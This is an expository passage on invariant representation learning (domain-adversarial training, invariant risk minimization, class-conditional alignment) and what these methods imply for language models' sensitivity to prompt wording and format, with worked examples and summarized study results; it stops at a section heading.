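# Invariant representation learning and the robustness of language models to prompt wording

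## Prompt sensitivity and three kinds of invariance

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer a given text, called the prompt. Prompt sensitivity is a model's tendency to change its answer when the wording or layout of the prompt changes but the meaning does not. Researchers in image recognition faced a similar problem earlier, when classifiers that did well on photographs from one source often did badly on photographs from another. One response was invariant representation learning, a family of methods that train a model so that some part of its computation stays the same when the source or style of the input changes. Work on prompts has since borrowed from these methods, which differ in what they keep the same.

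### One question in two templates

Prompt variants are versions of a prompt that the writer intends to have the same meaning. They can differ in wording, as paraphrases do, or in layout. A template, or format, is a reusable layout into which any question can go. The two templates below contain the same question, with the options in the same order. The question comes from *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026), a study of how prompt format affects models' internal states.

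```
Template 1
Question: What do plants need to make food?
Choices:
A: only sunlight
B: water and sunlight
C: only air
D: only water
Answer:

Template 2
What do plants need to make food? Options: (1) only sunlight;
(2) water and sunlight; (3) only air; (4) only water.
Reply with one number.
```

A person would pick "water and sunlight" both times. A prompt-sensitive model might reply B to template 1 and 3 to template 2. Those replies are invented, but real models do flip in this way. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 50 questions from each of several tests, using 12 templates for each question, and had people mark the answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 for 43 of the 50 questions. For the other 7, whether it was right depended on the template. On GPQA-Diamond,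 a much harder science test, correctness depended on the template for 24 of the 50.

### How far accuracy moves

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on six multiple-choice tests. They edited the questions in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, and for each group of edits they recorded the largest fall in accuracy from the unedited prompt. Padding the prompt with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end lowered accuracy by an average of 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, but only 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Typos, split words and similar damage lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Paraphrasing had a milder effect, lowering accuracy by 5.7 points for GPT-5 and less than 1.2 for every other model in the main comparison. However,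 another language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language.

Paraphrases chosen to cause errors have larger effects. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a generator of meaning-preserving rewordings built to test factual robustness. In the worst case on one question set, its rewordings led GPT-5 to give wrong answers to about a quarter of the questions it had first answered correctly. The evidence for newer models is more limited. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of invented alien creatures, the mean score of Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 across six wordings of the task, and that of GPT-6 Astra from 2.13 to 5.07. Each mean is based on few responses, and the wordings are not strictly equivalent (one adds that the creature evolved on its planet).

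The most quoted figures are now mainly of historical interest. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Sclar and colleagues found that prompt formatting changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points.

The gap between the best and worst accuracy across a set of formats is called the spread. A large spread can have causes other than the model misunderstanding the question. The instructions may give too little detail. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) found spreads of about 2–3% on multiple-choice tests with clear instructions and 20–30% with minimal ones. The scoring may also be too rigid. When Hua and colleagues replaced automatic scoring of the answer options with a language model that judged the meaning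 of each reply, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Or the model may choose the same answer but fail to put it in the required format. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked for news categories in JSON, a structured data format. One rewording cut the share of Llama 3 8B's replies with usable JSON from 95% to 15%, but the chosen categories mostly stayed the same.

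Models can still be sensitive to prompts, and even clear instructions do not help if they are in the wrong place. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the instruction away from the text to classify, and five small models lost between 6 and 47 points on news topics and film reviews. The same change caused no consistent loss on two reasoning tests.

The spread can also be too small to reveal the problem. Take two questions and two templates, and suppose that a model answers question 1 correctly only in template A and question 2 correctly only in template B. Each template scores 50%, so the spread is zero, yet every answer depends on the template. Brittlebench handles this by splitting the variance of correctness C into two parts:

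Var(C) = (variance between questions of their average correctness) + (average variance within a question across variants)

In the toy case, the between-question part is 0 and the within-question part is 0.25, which is all of the variance. In the real data, the within-question part made up more than a quarter of the total for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the others. Some of that may be ordinary randomness in the models' output, because each prompt ran only once. Sadrieh (2026) reached a similar view in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* by comparing the best-to-worst gap for whole datasets with the same gap taken question by question. On average, 54% of the question-level gap disappears from the dataset-level figure, so there is usually no single bad template to avoid.

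### Terms from the study of images

The standard example in the literature on images is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert. The network learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

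Several terms describe what went wrong. The network first turns a picture x into a list of numbers, its representation φ(x), and a final classifier w turns those numbers into a label, so the whole predictor is f(x) = w(φ(x)). Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the training examples and minimizes the average error:

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This expression does not separate the shape of the animal from the colour of the grass. Green is a spurious feature because it predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The beach picture is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it comes from conditions the training data do not represent.

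An environment, or domain, is a condition under which someone collected data, such as a country, a camera or a hospital. Comparing environments can expose spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one country's pictures and 90% in another's. The link between cows and green varies between the countries, while cows look the same in both. Ordinary training shuffles the two sets together and so loses this difference. A representation learned by using it might "remove the background color", as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) puts it.

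In *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025) explicitly compare a prompt's format to an image's colour or background. By the same analogy, a template corresponds to a domain, and the correct answer to the label. Rewording or reformatting a prompt corresponds to augmentation, which means training on altered copies of an example that keep its label, such as rotated or cropped pictures. A spurious feature might be a heading that happens to appear more often with one answer than another.

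### Three demands under one name

"Invariant" can mean several things, and Wang and Veitch (2022) point out in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* that these often contradict one another. Below, X is an input, Y is its correct answer, and P₁ and P₂ are probabilities in two environments.

Distribution invariance concerns the features alone. Every feature value must be equally common in both environments:

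P₁(φ(X)) = P₂(φ(X))

Domain-adversarial training imposes this demand, by training the representation against a second network that has to identify the environment from the features.

Predictive invariance concerns the link from features to answers. Inputs with the same features must have the same chance of each answer in both environments:

P₁(Y | φ(X)) = P₂(Y | φ(X))

Invariant risk minimization aims at this by looking for features on which one final classifier is the best possible in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, for the usual loss functions, this amounts to requiring that every feature value found in both environments has the same average answer in each. With yes/no answers, the average is the probability of "yes", which gives the formula above.

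Pairwise invariance compares individual inputs, not populations. If t is a change that turns an input into a variant of itself, then

φ(x) = φ(t(x)), or, for the output alone, f(x) = f(t(x))

A consistency loss trains for invariance directly by penalizing differences in how a model handles variants of the same input. Plain augmentation encourages invariance only indirectly, because it rewards the correct label on each variant without comparing the variants with each other.

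A small invented dataset shows how much the three demands differ. It has 100 yes/no questions in an exam template, 70 of which have the correct answer "yes", and 100 different questions in a chat template, 40 of which do. This difference in how often each answer is correct is called a label shift, and it lets a model improve its score by learning the template. A model that always said "yes" would score 55%, whereas one that said "yes" to every exam prompt and "no" to every chat prompt would score 65% without reading the questions. The table lists four features that a model might compute from these prompts and shows which of the three demands each feature meets.

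| Feature | Distribution invariance | Predictive invariance | Pairwise invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Fails: "yes" in 70% of exam prompts, 40% of chat prompts | Holds | Holds |
| A guess from the question alone, right 80% of the time | Fails: "yes" in 62% and 44% | Fails: a "yes" is right 90% and 73% of the time | Holds |
| The template | Fails | Holds, but emptily | Fails |
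| The same number for every prompt | Holds | Fails: "yes" is correct 70% and 40% of the time | Holds |

The row for the correct answer shows a problem with distribution invariance, which rejects the best feature a model could have. For the imperfect guess, suppose it is equally reliable on "yes" and "no" questions. Among the exam prompts, the guess is then "yes" for 56 of the 70 questions where that is right and for 6 of the 30 where it is wrong, so a "yes" guess is correct 56 times in 62. Among the chat prompts, it is correct 32 times in 44. The guess does not depend on the template at all, but it still fails predictive invariance because "yes" is the correct answer more often in the exam set.

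A feature that records only the template satisfies predictive invariance trivially. Its value is always "exam" in one set and "chat" in the other, so the two sets share no value on which to compare them. This matters more for prompts than for many photographs because the template can be read from every prompt. A constant feature satisfies two of the invariance conditions but is useless for predicting the answer, so every method combines its invariance term with a prediction term.

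### Pairs of prompts and unpaired photographs

The two fields differ most in the data they can obtain. Wang and Veitch use the case of a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied between clinics, and the possible causes included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. Each photograph comes from one clinic, and researchers can't know how the same eye would have looked through another clinic's camera without sending the patient there. Software can make pairs by rotating or darkening a picture, but programmers can't imitate the difference between two clinics in this way. Researchers can therefore only compare one population of pictures with another, which is all that distribution invariance and predictive invariance require.

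Examples are easier to pair across environments when the data are prompts. In Sadrieh's notation, template l turns a raw question and answer (Xⱼ, Yⱼ) into a prompt and an expected response (xⱼ,ₗ, yⱼ,ₗ), and every question j can be run through every template l. If all 200 questions in the invented dataset appear in both templates, each template has 110 "yes" answers out of 200, or 55%, so the label shift is gone and the template no longer predicts the answer. On such data, pairwise invariance also implies the other two kinds, because if the features of each question agree across the templates, both environments contain exactly the same features attached to the same answers.

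The pairs have to be chosen carefully, because paired prompts may need different outputs. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) matches multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in and open versions of one question, which call for different replies. Even the plant question has the correct reply B in one template and 2 in the other, so requiring identical output text would force a mistake. Sadrieh therefore restricts the methods that compare variants to "label-consistent" templates, those with the same expected response to every question. Paired prompts may also need different features. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, record a model's internal states for one picture under two prompts, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?". Although the data are paired, the tasks differ, so a model that computed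 identical features for both prompts could not answer both.

Whether two prompts mean the same thing is sometimes a matter of judgement. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of meeting someone "at the club" and "at the nightclub", which are not paraphrases if the club is, say, a sports club. Romanou and colleagues accept an edit if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. A language model acting as judge checked 2,400 questions with typos, deleted words, or split or merged words, and found five that failed this test. In those five, the edits damaged words that carried the question's logic, as splitting "greater than" can do.

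## Domain-adversarial training and its failures

Domain-adversarial training aims at distribution invariance and works on unpaired data. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues described the method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) for domain adaptation. In this problem, a developer has labelled examples from one environment, the source, but only unlabelled examples from another, the target, where the model has to work. The source might be film reviews marked as positive or negative, and the target unmarked book reviews.

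### How the training works

The method has three parts. A feature extractor φ turns an input into features. A label classifier w predicts the answer from the features. A domain classifier d, also called the adversary, predicts from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target. One training step goes as follows:

1. The feature extractor computes features for a labelled source example and an unlabelled target example.
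2. The label classifier predicts the answer to the source example, which gives the label loss. The target example has no known answer and plays no part here.
3. The domain classifier predicts the environment of both examples, which gives the domain loss.
4. The software adjusts w to lower the label loss, d to lower the domain loss, and φ to lower the label loss while raising the domain loss.

A single expression combines the two losses:

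E = L_label(φ, w) − α L_domain(φ, d)

Training looks for a φ and w that minimize E and a d that maximizes it. The weight α sets how much hiding the environment counts relative to predicting the answer. (Ganin and colleagues write this weight as λ, a letter with another use below.)

Step 4 needs only a small change to ordinary training software. For each adjustable number in a network, the software computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. It then lowers the number if the gradient is positive and raises it if the gradient is negative. Ganin and colleagues place a gradient reversal layer between φ and d, which passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. Suppose that α = 1 and that, for some number in φ, the label loss has a gradient of 0.2 and the domain loss has a gradient of 0.5. Without the reversal layer, the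 total is 0.7, so training lowers the number, which makes the environments easier to tell apart. With the layer, the total is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so training raises the number, which increases the label loss slightly and the domain loss by more.

In a small demonstration, Ganin and colleagues drew two interlocking crescents of points as the source and rotated a similar set by 35 degrees to make the target. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units misclassified some of the target points. The same network with domain-adversarial training classified every point in both sets correctly. The method also beat earlier ones on tests with images and product reviews.

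### The error bound behind the method

The motivation was a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which limits how badly a classifier h can do in the target. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give it in this form for yes/no answers:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D(S, T) + λ* + (a term that shrinks as the samples grow)

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of the classifier h in the source and the target. D(S, T) measures how much the inputs differ between the two environments. It is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the source and the target assign to any region on which two of the available classifiers disagree. It depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled examples are enough to estimate it. In practice, researchers estimate a distance of this kind by training a classifier to separate the environments.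 If that classifier has error rate e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 2 for perfect separation and 0 for random guessing.

The remaining term, λ*, is the best joint error. It is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single available classifier can reach:

λ* = min over h of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

Domain-adversarial training tries to reduce the first two terms. Training the label classifier lowers the source error, and training φ against d lowers the distance. The method does not measure λ*, because λ* depends on the target's answers, which the method does not use. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that the target error can be low only if λ* is low. But λ* also depends on φ, because it takes into account only classifiers that use φ's features. A change in φ that lowers the distance can therefore raise λ*.

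### Matching features to the wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the answer is 1 for those above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the answer is 1 for those below 1½. A single rule, "answer 1 if x lies between −½ and 1½", is right on both domains, so λ* starts at 0.

Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can do better than chance. The answers, however, no longer agree:

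| Input | Environment | Correct answer | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | Source | 0 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | Source | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | Target | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.75 | Target | 0 | 0.75 |

Any answer a classifier gives for a feature value is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so its two error rates sum to 1, and λ* has risen from 0 to 1. A classifier with no errors in the source is therefore wrong about every target input.

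A better alignment is for the feature extractor to map each target input x to 2 − x. The features are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but now 1.25 becomes 0.75 and 1.75 becomes 0.25, which agrees with the source. Both alignments give zero source error and zero distance, so the training loss is the same for both, and minimizing it does not favor the right one.

This failure is usually less likely with prompts than with photographs, because a training set normally includes correct answers for every template, so a wrong match between templates would raise the label loss. It can still occur when a template has no answers in the training data, as with a collection of unlabelled user prompts.

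### Templates with different answers

Having labels in every environment does not protect against label shift. In the invented dataset from the previous section, "yes" is the correct answer to 70% of the exam prompts and 40% of the chat prompts. If training succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution in both templates. Any classifier that uses only those features must then answer "yes" at the same rate, p, in both.

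Among the exam prompts, the share of "yes" answers is off by |0.7 − p|. Each wrong answer changes the count of "yes" answers by one, so the error rate must be at least |0.7 − p|. The same reasoning gives at least |0.4 − p| for the chat prompts. Therefore:

(exam error) + (chat error) ≥ |0.7 − p| + |0.4 − p| ≥ |0.7 − 0.4| = 0.3

A model that could otherwise answer every question correctly would still get at least 15% wrong on average over the two templates. If it made no mistakes on the exam prompts, it would get at least 30% of the chat prompts wrong. Imperfect alignment lowers the minimum error. If the features still allow the two "yes" rates to differ by 0.1, the two error rates need only sum to 0.2.

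Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit of the same kind:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [JS(Y_S, Y_T) − JS(φ_S, φ_T)]²

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that do not overlap. The first distance compares the correct answers in the two environments, and the second compares the features. The limit applies when the first is at least as large as the second. As the features become more alike, the second distance shrinks and the limit rises. For 70% and 40% with perfectly matched features, the formula gives about 0.033, far below the 0.3 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues note that their limit is not always tight. In their own counterexample, the errors sum to 1 but the limit is 0, because the two answers are equally common in both environments.

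They also looked for the effect in experiments on three collections of digit images in which some digits are more common than others. In four transfers from one collection to another, domain-adversarial training raised target accuracy within the first ten iterations. Target accuracy then drifted down while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory, but label shift may not be the only cause. Training might also have begun to match some digits to the wrong ones, as in the counterexample.

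Putting every question into every template gives the correct answers the same distribution in each template. This removes the label shift and the limit it causes, so hiding the template no longer conflicts with answering well.

The limit applies again when templates are tied to particular tasks. In Sadrieh's formal description of instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks written as instructions, each dataset has its own set of templates. A template that asks for the sentiment of a film review is useless for an arithmetic problem. If an adversary has to identify the template across such a mixture, features that hide the template also hide the task. For example, one template might always ask yes/no questions and another always ask for a colour. If the features are identical for both templates, the model gives a yes/no reply to the same share q of prompts from each. At least 1 −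 q of its replies to the first template and at least q of its replies to the second are then wrong, so the two error rates sum to at least 1.

An adversary that compares only templates of the same dataset avoids this conflict if every question appears in every template. Naturally collected prompts lack this control. People who write in different styles may also ask different questions, and nobody has recorded how each question would be worded in another style.

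### Alignment within each answer

A common repair is to match the features separately for each correct answer:

P₁(φ(X) | Y = y) = P₂(φ(X) | Y = y) for every answer y

This is class-conditional alignment, which allows "yes" to be more common in one template as long as "yes" questions have the same distribution of representations in both templates, and "no" questions do too. In the invented dataset, the correct answer meets this condition, and the template itself still fails it, as it should. The guess that is right 80% of the time also meets the condition, because it is "yes" for 80% of the "yes" questions and 20% of the "no" questions in both templates. That guess failed both distribution invariance and predictive invariance.

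In domain adaptation the target has no labels, so its examples can't be grouped by answer. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, work around this by reweighting the source so that each answer is as common there as in the target. This requires the ratio r of each answer's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, which they estimate from the model's mistakes.

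The invented dataset shows how. Let the exam prompts be the labelled source and the chat prompts the unlabelled target, and use the guess that is right 80% of the time. In the exam set, 56% of all prompts are "yes" questions with a "yes" guess and 6% are "no" questions with a "yes" guess. The corresponding figures for a "no" guess are 14% and 24%. In the chat set, 44% of the guesses are "yes" and 56% are "no". If the guess makes mistakes at the same rate in both sets, the ratios must satisfy:

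0.56 r(yes) + 0.06 r(no) = 0.44

0.14 r(yes) + 0.24 r(no) = 0.56

The solution is r(yes) = 4/7 and r(no) = 2. With these weights, the 70 "yes" and 30 "no" exam questions count as 40 and 60, the true proportions in the chat set. The domain classifier then compares the reweighted source with the target. The solution can be unstable with real data, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues find the non-negative ratios that come closest to satisfying the equations, and update those ratios during training.

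On 100 adaptation tasks with mismatched answer frequencies, the reweighted form of domain-adversarial training improved on the original by 6.55% on average, with the largest gains where the mismatch was large. Reweighting also improved conditional domain-adversarial networks, in which the domain classifier receives the model's predictions along with the features, by an average of 2.25%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the lower limit on error applies to these networks too, so giving the domain classifier those predictions does not by itself avoid the problem. Their proof also covers any number of possible answers.

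Reweighting does not fix the counterexample with the reversed answers, because answers 0 and 1 are equally common in both environments. Every ratio is therefore 1, and the reweighted method is identical to the original. Reweighting works if each answer's features form their own cluster, in the same place in both environments. Training sets of prompts usually have labels in every template, so a developer could sort the prompts by answer instead of estimating the ratios. Sorting works for multiple-choice tests but is hard to extend to essays or code, where almost every correct reply is different.

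### Information left in the features

The argument so far has assumed that training makes the features alike. The usual evidence for this is that the domain classifier's accuracy falls to chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether that evidence is reliable. They trained small networks to predict either the sentiment of Twitter messages or whether a message mentioned another user, and used gradient reversal to try to hide the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimated from location and wording. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

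During training the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the representation and trained a fresh classifier on it, with the same design as the adversary. The fresh classifier did better than chance in every case:

| Task and hidden attribute | Recovered without an adversary | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
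| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable information in the first case but very little of the information about gender. On messages that neither the network nor the adversary had seen, recovery of race from the sentiment model rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

A feature extractor can defeat one adversary without removing the information, by keeping the features in a form that the adversary classifies poorly at that stage of training. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once, but no setting removed all the information. Five adversaries reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment model to 54.8%, but with ten the model could no longer learn the sentiment task. Rare words seem to be part of the reason some information remained. The messages for which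 the fresh classifiers consistently identified the writer's race contained rarer words, which may have received too few updates during training.

Results were worse when the attribute was linked to the answer, as in a training set with label shift. When one group wrote most of the positive messages and the other most of the negative ones, a newly trained classifier recovered the writer's race with 60.6% accuracy after standard adversarial training. Larger adversaries raised this to as much as 69.4%.

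These were one-layer networks of a now obsolete kind, and a classifier may not use all the information that can be recovered from its features, so its answers could be identical for two groups even though its features differ. Still, the experiment shows that an adversary at chance is weak evidence that features are invariant. The adversary's error gives an estimate of the distance between environments in the Ben-David bound, and a poor adversary makes that estimate too low.

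### Tests on language models

*Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wright and Augenstein, 2020) applied gradient reversal to BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT, early pretrained language models that classify text instead of generating it. The two tasks were judging the sentiment of reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, and detecting rumours in tweets about five news events. In each run, the models trained on all but one of the product categories or events and were tested on the one left out, whose unlabelled texts were available to the adversary. The study is also a chapter of the thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025).

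In *QAGAN* (2022), Shrivastava and Wang trained DistilBERT to find answers in passages while an adversary identified which dataset a question came from. They trained the model to make the adversary's output match randomly chosen datasets, instead of reversing the gradient. Over their baseline, they report relative gains of 15.2% in exact matches and 5.6% in F1, which also gives credit for partly correct answers. But this model also had a redesigned output layer and extra training on data from the test domains. The table below compares models with the same output layer and no such extra training.

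| Model and task | Measure | No adversary | With adversary, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | Accuracy | 89.5 | 89.3 and 89.6 |
| BERT, sentiment | Accuracy | 91.0 | 90.6 and 90.8 |
| DistilBERT, rumours | F1 | 62.3 | 61.4 and 61.7 |
| BERT, rumours | F1 | 63.3 | 62.5 and 62.8 |
| DistilBERT, six question-answering sets | F1 | 45.8 | 44.8 and 44.2 |

The adversary made almost no difference to sentiment and slightly lowered the other scores. The two versions in each of the first four rows differ in which layer the adversary is attached to, and those in the last row differ in whether it receives one summary vector or all the internal features. The question-answering model with both an adversary and the redesigned output layer scored 46.0, just above the baseline. Shrivastava and Wang did not test that output layer without the adversary, so their results do not show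 which change helped.

In both studies, plots of the features showed the domains moving closer together, at least in some settings, but scores did not improve. Label shift cannot explain this in the sentiment task, because every product category had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. Wright and Augenstein suggest that pretrained models are already fairly robust to such changes of domain, which leaves the adversary little to improve. They gave the adversarial loss a weight of only 0.003, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of a larger weight.

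*UniBERT* (2025), by Avram, Lupaşcu and colleagues, appears more favourable. Its adversary tries to identify the language of a text, and training discourages features that reveal it. The models were trained on Wikipedia in 107 languages. Fine-tuning them on all the languages of a task together, instead of one at a time, improved their scores by 7.72% on average, compared with 1.17% for several larger models. Avram and colleagues credit the adversary with much of the difference. But neither figure comes from comparing UniBERT with a copy trained without an adversary. The UniBERT models were also smaller than all the models in the comparison group, and small models may simply gain more from extra data.

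No published work appears to use an adversary to hide the prompt template of a generative model. Sadrieh's review sorts methods of training models for prompt robustness into three groups: training on more prompt variants, consistency losses on the outputs, and losses that pull the internal features of variants together. None of these methods trains a classifier to identify the template and then hides the template from it. One of them, GANPrompt, uses an adversarial network, but to generate varied prompts.

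The most similar method is latent adversarial paraphrasing, introduced in *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025). The paraphrases on which Llama 2 13B did worst tended to lie further from the original prompt in the model's internal features, though the correlation between distance and loss of quality was a modest 0.36. The method therefore alters those features directly. An inner loop searches for the largest change to the features that leaves the loss on the correct response almost the same, and treats this change as a paraphrase. An outer loop then trains the model to give the correct response despite the change. On the worst of ten paraphrases of each request, a judge preferred the model's response to a reference answer 0.5 to 4 percentage points more often than with ordinary fine-tuning. The adversary never identifies a template, and the training does not require the features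 of different templates to have the same distribution. The method is therefore closer to augmentation than to domain-adversarial training, and its gains are not evidence about whether hiding the template from the model's features helps.

### Predictions for prompts

The label-shift limit gives the most exact prediction. If a model trains on exam prompts with 70% "yes" answers and chat prompts with 40%, and the adversary's weight is high enough to make the features identical, error averaged over the two prompt types cannot fall below 15%, however capable the model is. Repeating the experiment with every question in both templates should remove that limit, so any remaining loss of accuracy would have a different cause.

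Another possible cause is that the model needs some information about the template. If its features contained no trace of the template, the model could not determine whether to answer the plant question from the previous section with B or with 2. An adversary that examines only one summary vector might avoid this harm because later layers can still extract the template from the features of the other words in the prompt, but this also defeats the adversary's purpose. Adversarial training would need to remove differences that should not affect the answer and keep those that determine the form of the reply, and a template label does not distinguish between them.

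The counterexample implies that a model could answer wrongly in a new template with unlabelled prompts even when the adversary is at chance and accuracy on the labelled templates is high. Only a test with known answers in the new template would detect this failure.

Elazar and Goldberg's results suggest that a new classifier would often recover the template after adversarial training, probably more easily than it recovered an author's age, since headings and numbered options are easy to detect. The tests on BERT suggest that features can become more similar across templates without accuracy improving. Neither the adversary's score nor the similarity of the features can therefore replace a direct comparison of the model's answers across prompt variants.

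## Invariant risk minimization and the choice of environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims for predictive invariance. Unlike domain-adversarial training, it needs labelled examples from at least two environments but no data from the environment where the model will be used.

### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation φ on which a single classifier w is the best possible in every training environment. Let R_e(f) be the average loss of a predictor f in environment e, and write w∘φ for the predictor w(φ(x)). The problem is:

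minimize Σ R_e(w∘φ) over φ and w, summing over the training environments e,

subject to: in every e, no other classifier w̄ has a lower loss R_e(w̄∘φ)

Minimizing the sum alone would be ordinary training, with equal weight for each environment. The condition excludes any representation for which no single classifier is best in every environment. It also makes the problem bilevel, meaning that one optimization sits inside another, because testing a single candidate φ requires finding the best classifier in each environment.

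A small example shows what the condition does. The task is to predict Y from two inputs, X₁ and X₂:

X₁ = random noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + random noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + random noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. The variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction from both inputs gives X₁ a coefficient of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1), so the coefficients depend on the environment:

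| Inputs used | Coefficients when σ² = 10 | Coefficients when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 |
| X₂ alone | 20/21 | 40/41 |
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |

The regression on X₁ alone is the only one that is the same in both environments, so IRM selects it. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives coefficients of 1/16 and 15/16. The resulting predictor has a mean squared error below 1 in both environments, whereas the invariant predictor has an error of 10 in one and 20 in the other.

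The invariant predictor does better when X₂ changes enough. Arjovsky and colleagues allow a new environment to replace X₂ with the constant 1,000,000, as a broken instrument might. The ordinary predictor is then wrong by more than 900,000, while the predictor based on X₁ is unaffected. IRM therefore gives up accuracy in familiar conditions to protect against large changes, which is not worthwhile if those changes never occur. Distribution invariance would not help here because it would reject X₁, whose variance differs between the environments.

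### The penalty used in practice

Because the bilevel problem is hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a simpler one, IRMv1. The representation φ now outputs a single number, which is the prediction itself, and the classifier only multiplies that number by w = 1:

minimize Σ [R_e(φ) + λ (dR_e(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)²] over φ

The derivative measures how fast the loss in environment e would change if every prediction grew by the same small percentage. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling the predictions would not reduce the loss in any of them, so w = 1 is the best multiplier for all. The weight λ, which is unrelated to the best joint error λ* of the previous section, sets how much the derivative term counts relative to the prediction loss. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary training.

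For squared error, the derivative is twice the average of φ(X)(φ(X) − Y). For the ordinary predictor in the example, with coefficients 1/16 and 15/16, it is 0.59 when σ² = 10 and −0.59 when σ² = 20. Slightly smaller predictions would therefore reduce the loss in the first environment, and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second. The two derivatives cancel in pooled data, but IRMv1 squares them before adding, which gives a penalty of about 0.69λ. The only linear predictors with a derivative of zero in both environments are X₁ itself and the predictor that always outputs zero. X₁ has a larger error than the ordinary predictor, but once λ exceeds about 41, the penalty on the ordinary predictor outweighs that difference and X₁ has the lower IRMv1 objective.

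### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits. They built it as follows:

1. Each image gets the label 0 if the digit is 0–4 and 1 if it is 5–9.
2. A random 25% of the labels are flipped, so a model that reads every digit correctly is right 75% of the time.
3. Each image is coloured red or green. The colour matches the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

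Colour is thus a better guide than shape during training and a misleading one in the test.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 came within about six points of a model that never saw the colours. This result depends on the label noise. With clean labels, the shape would predict the label perfectly and the colour would not, so minimizing training error would favour the shape. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that ordinary training is especially useful when some available predictor makes no errors. They also chose IRMv1's settings partly by its test accuracy, an advantage that *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* criticizes.

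### Fewer environments than spurious features

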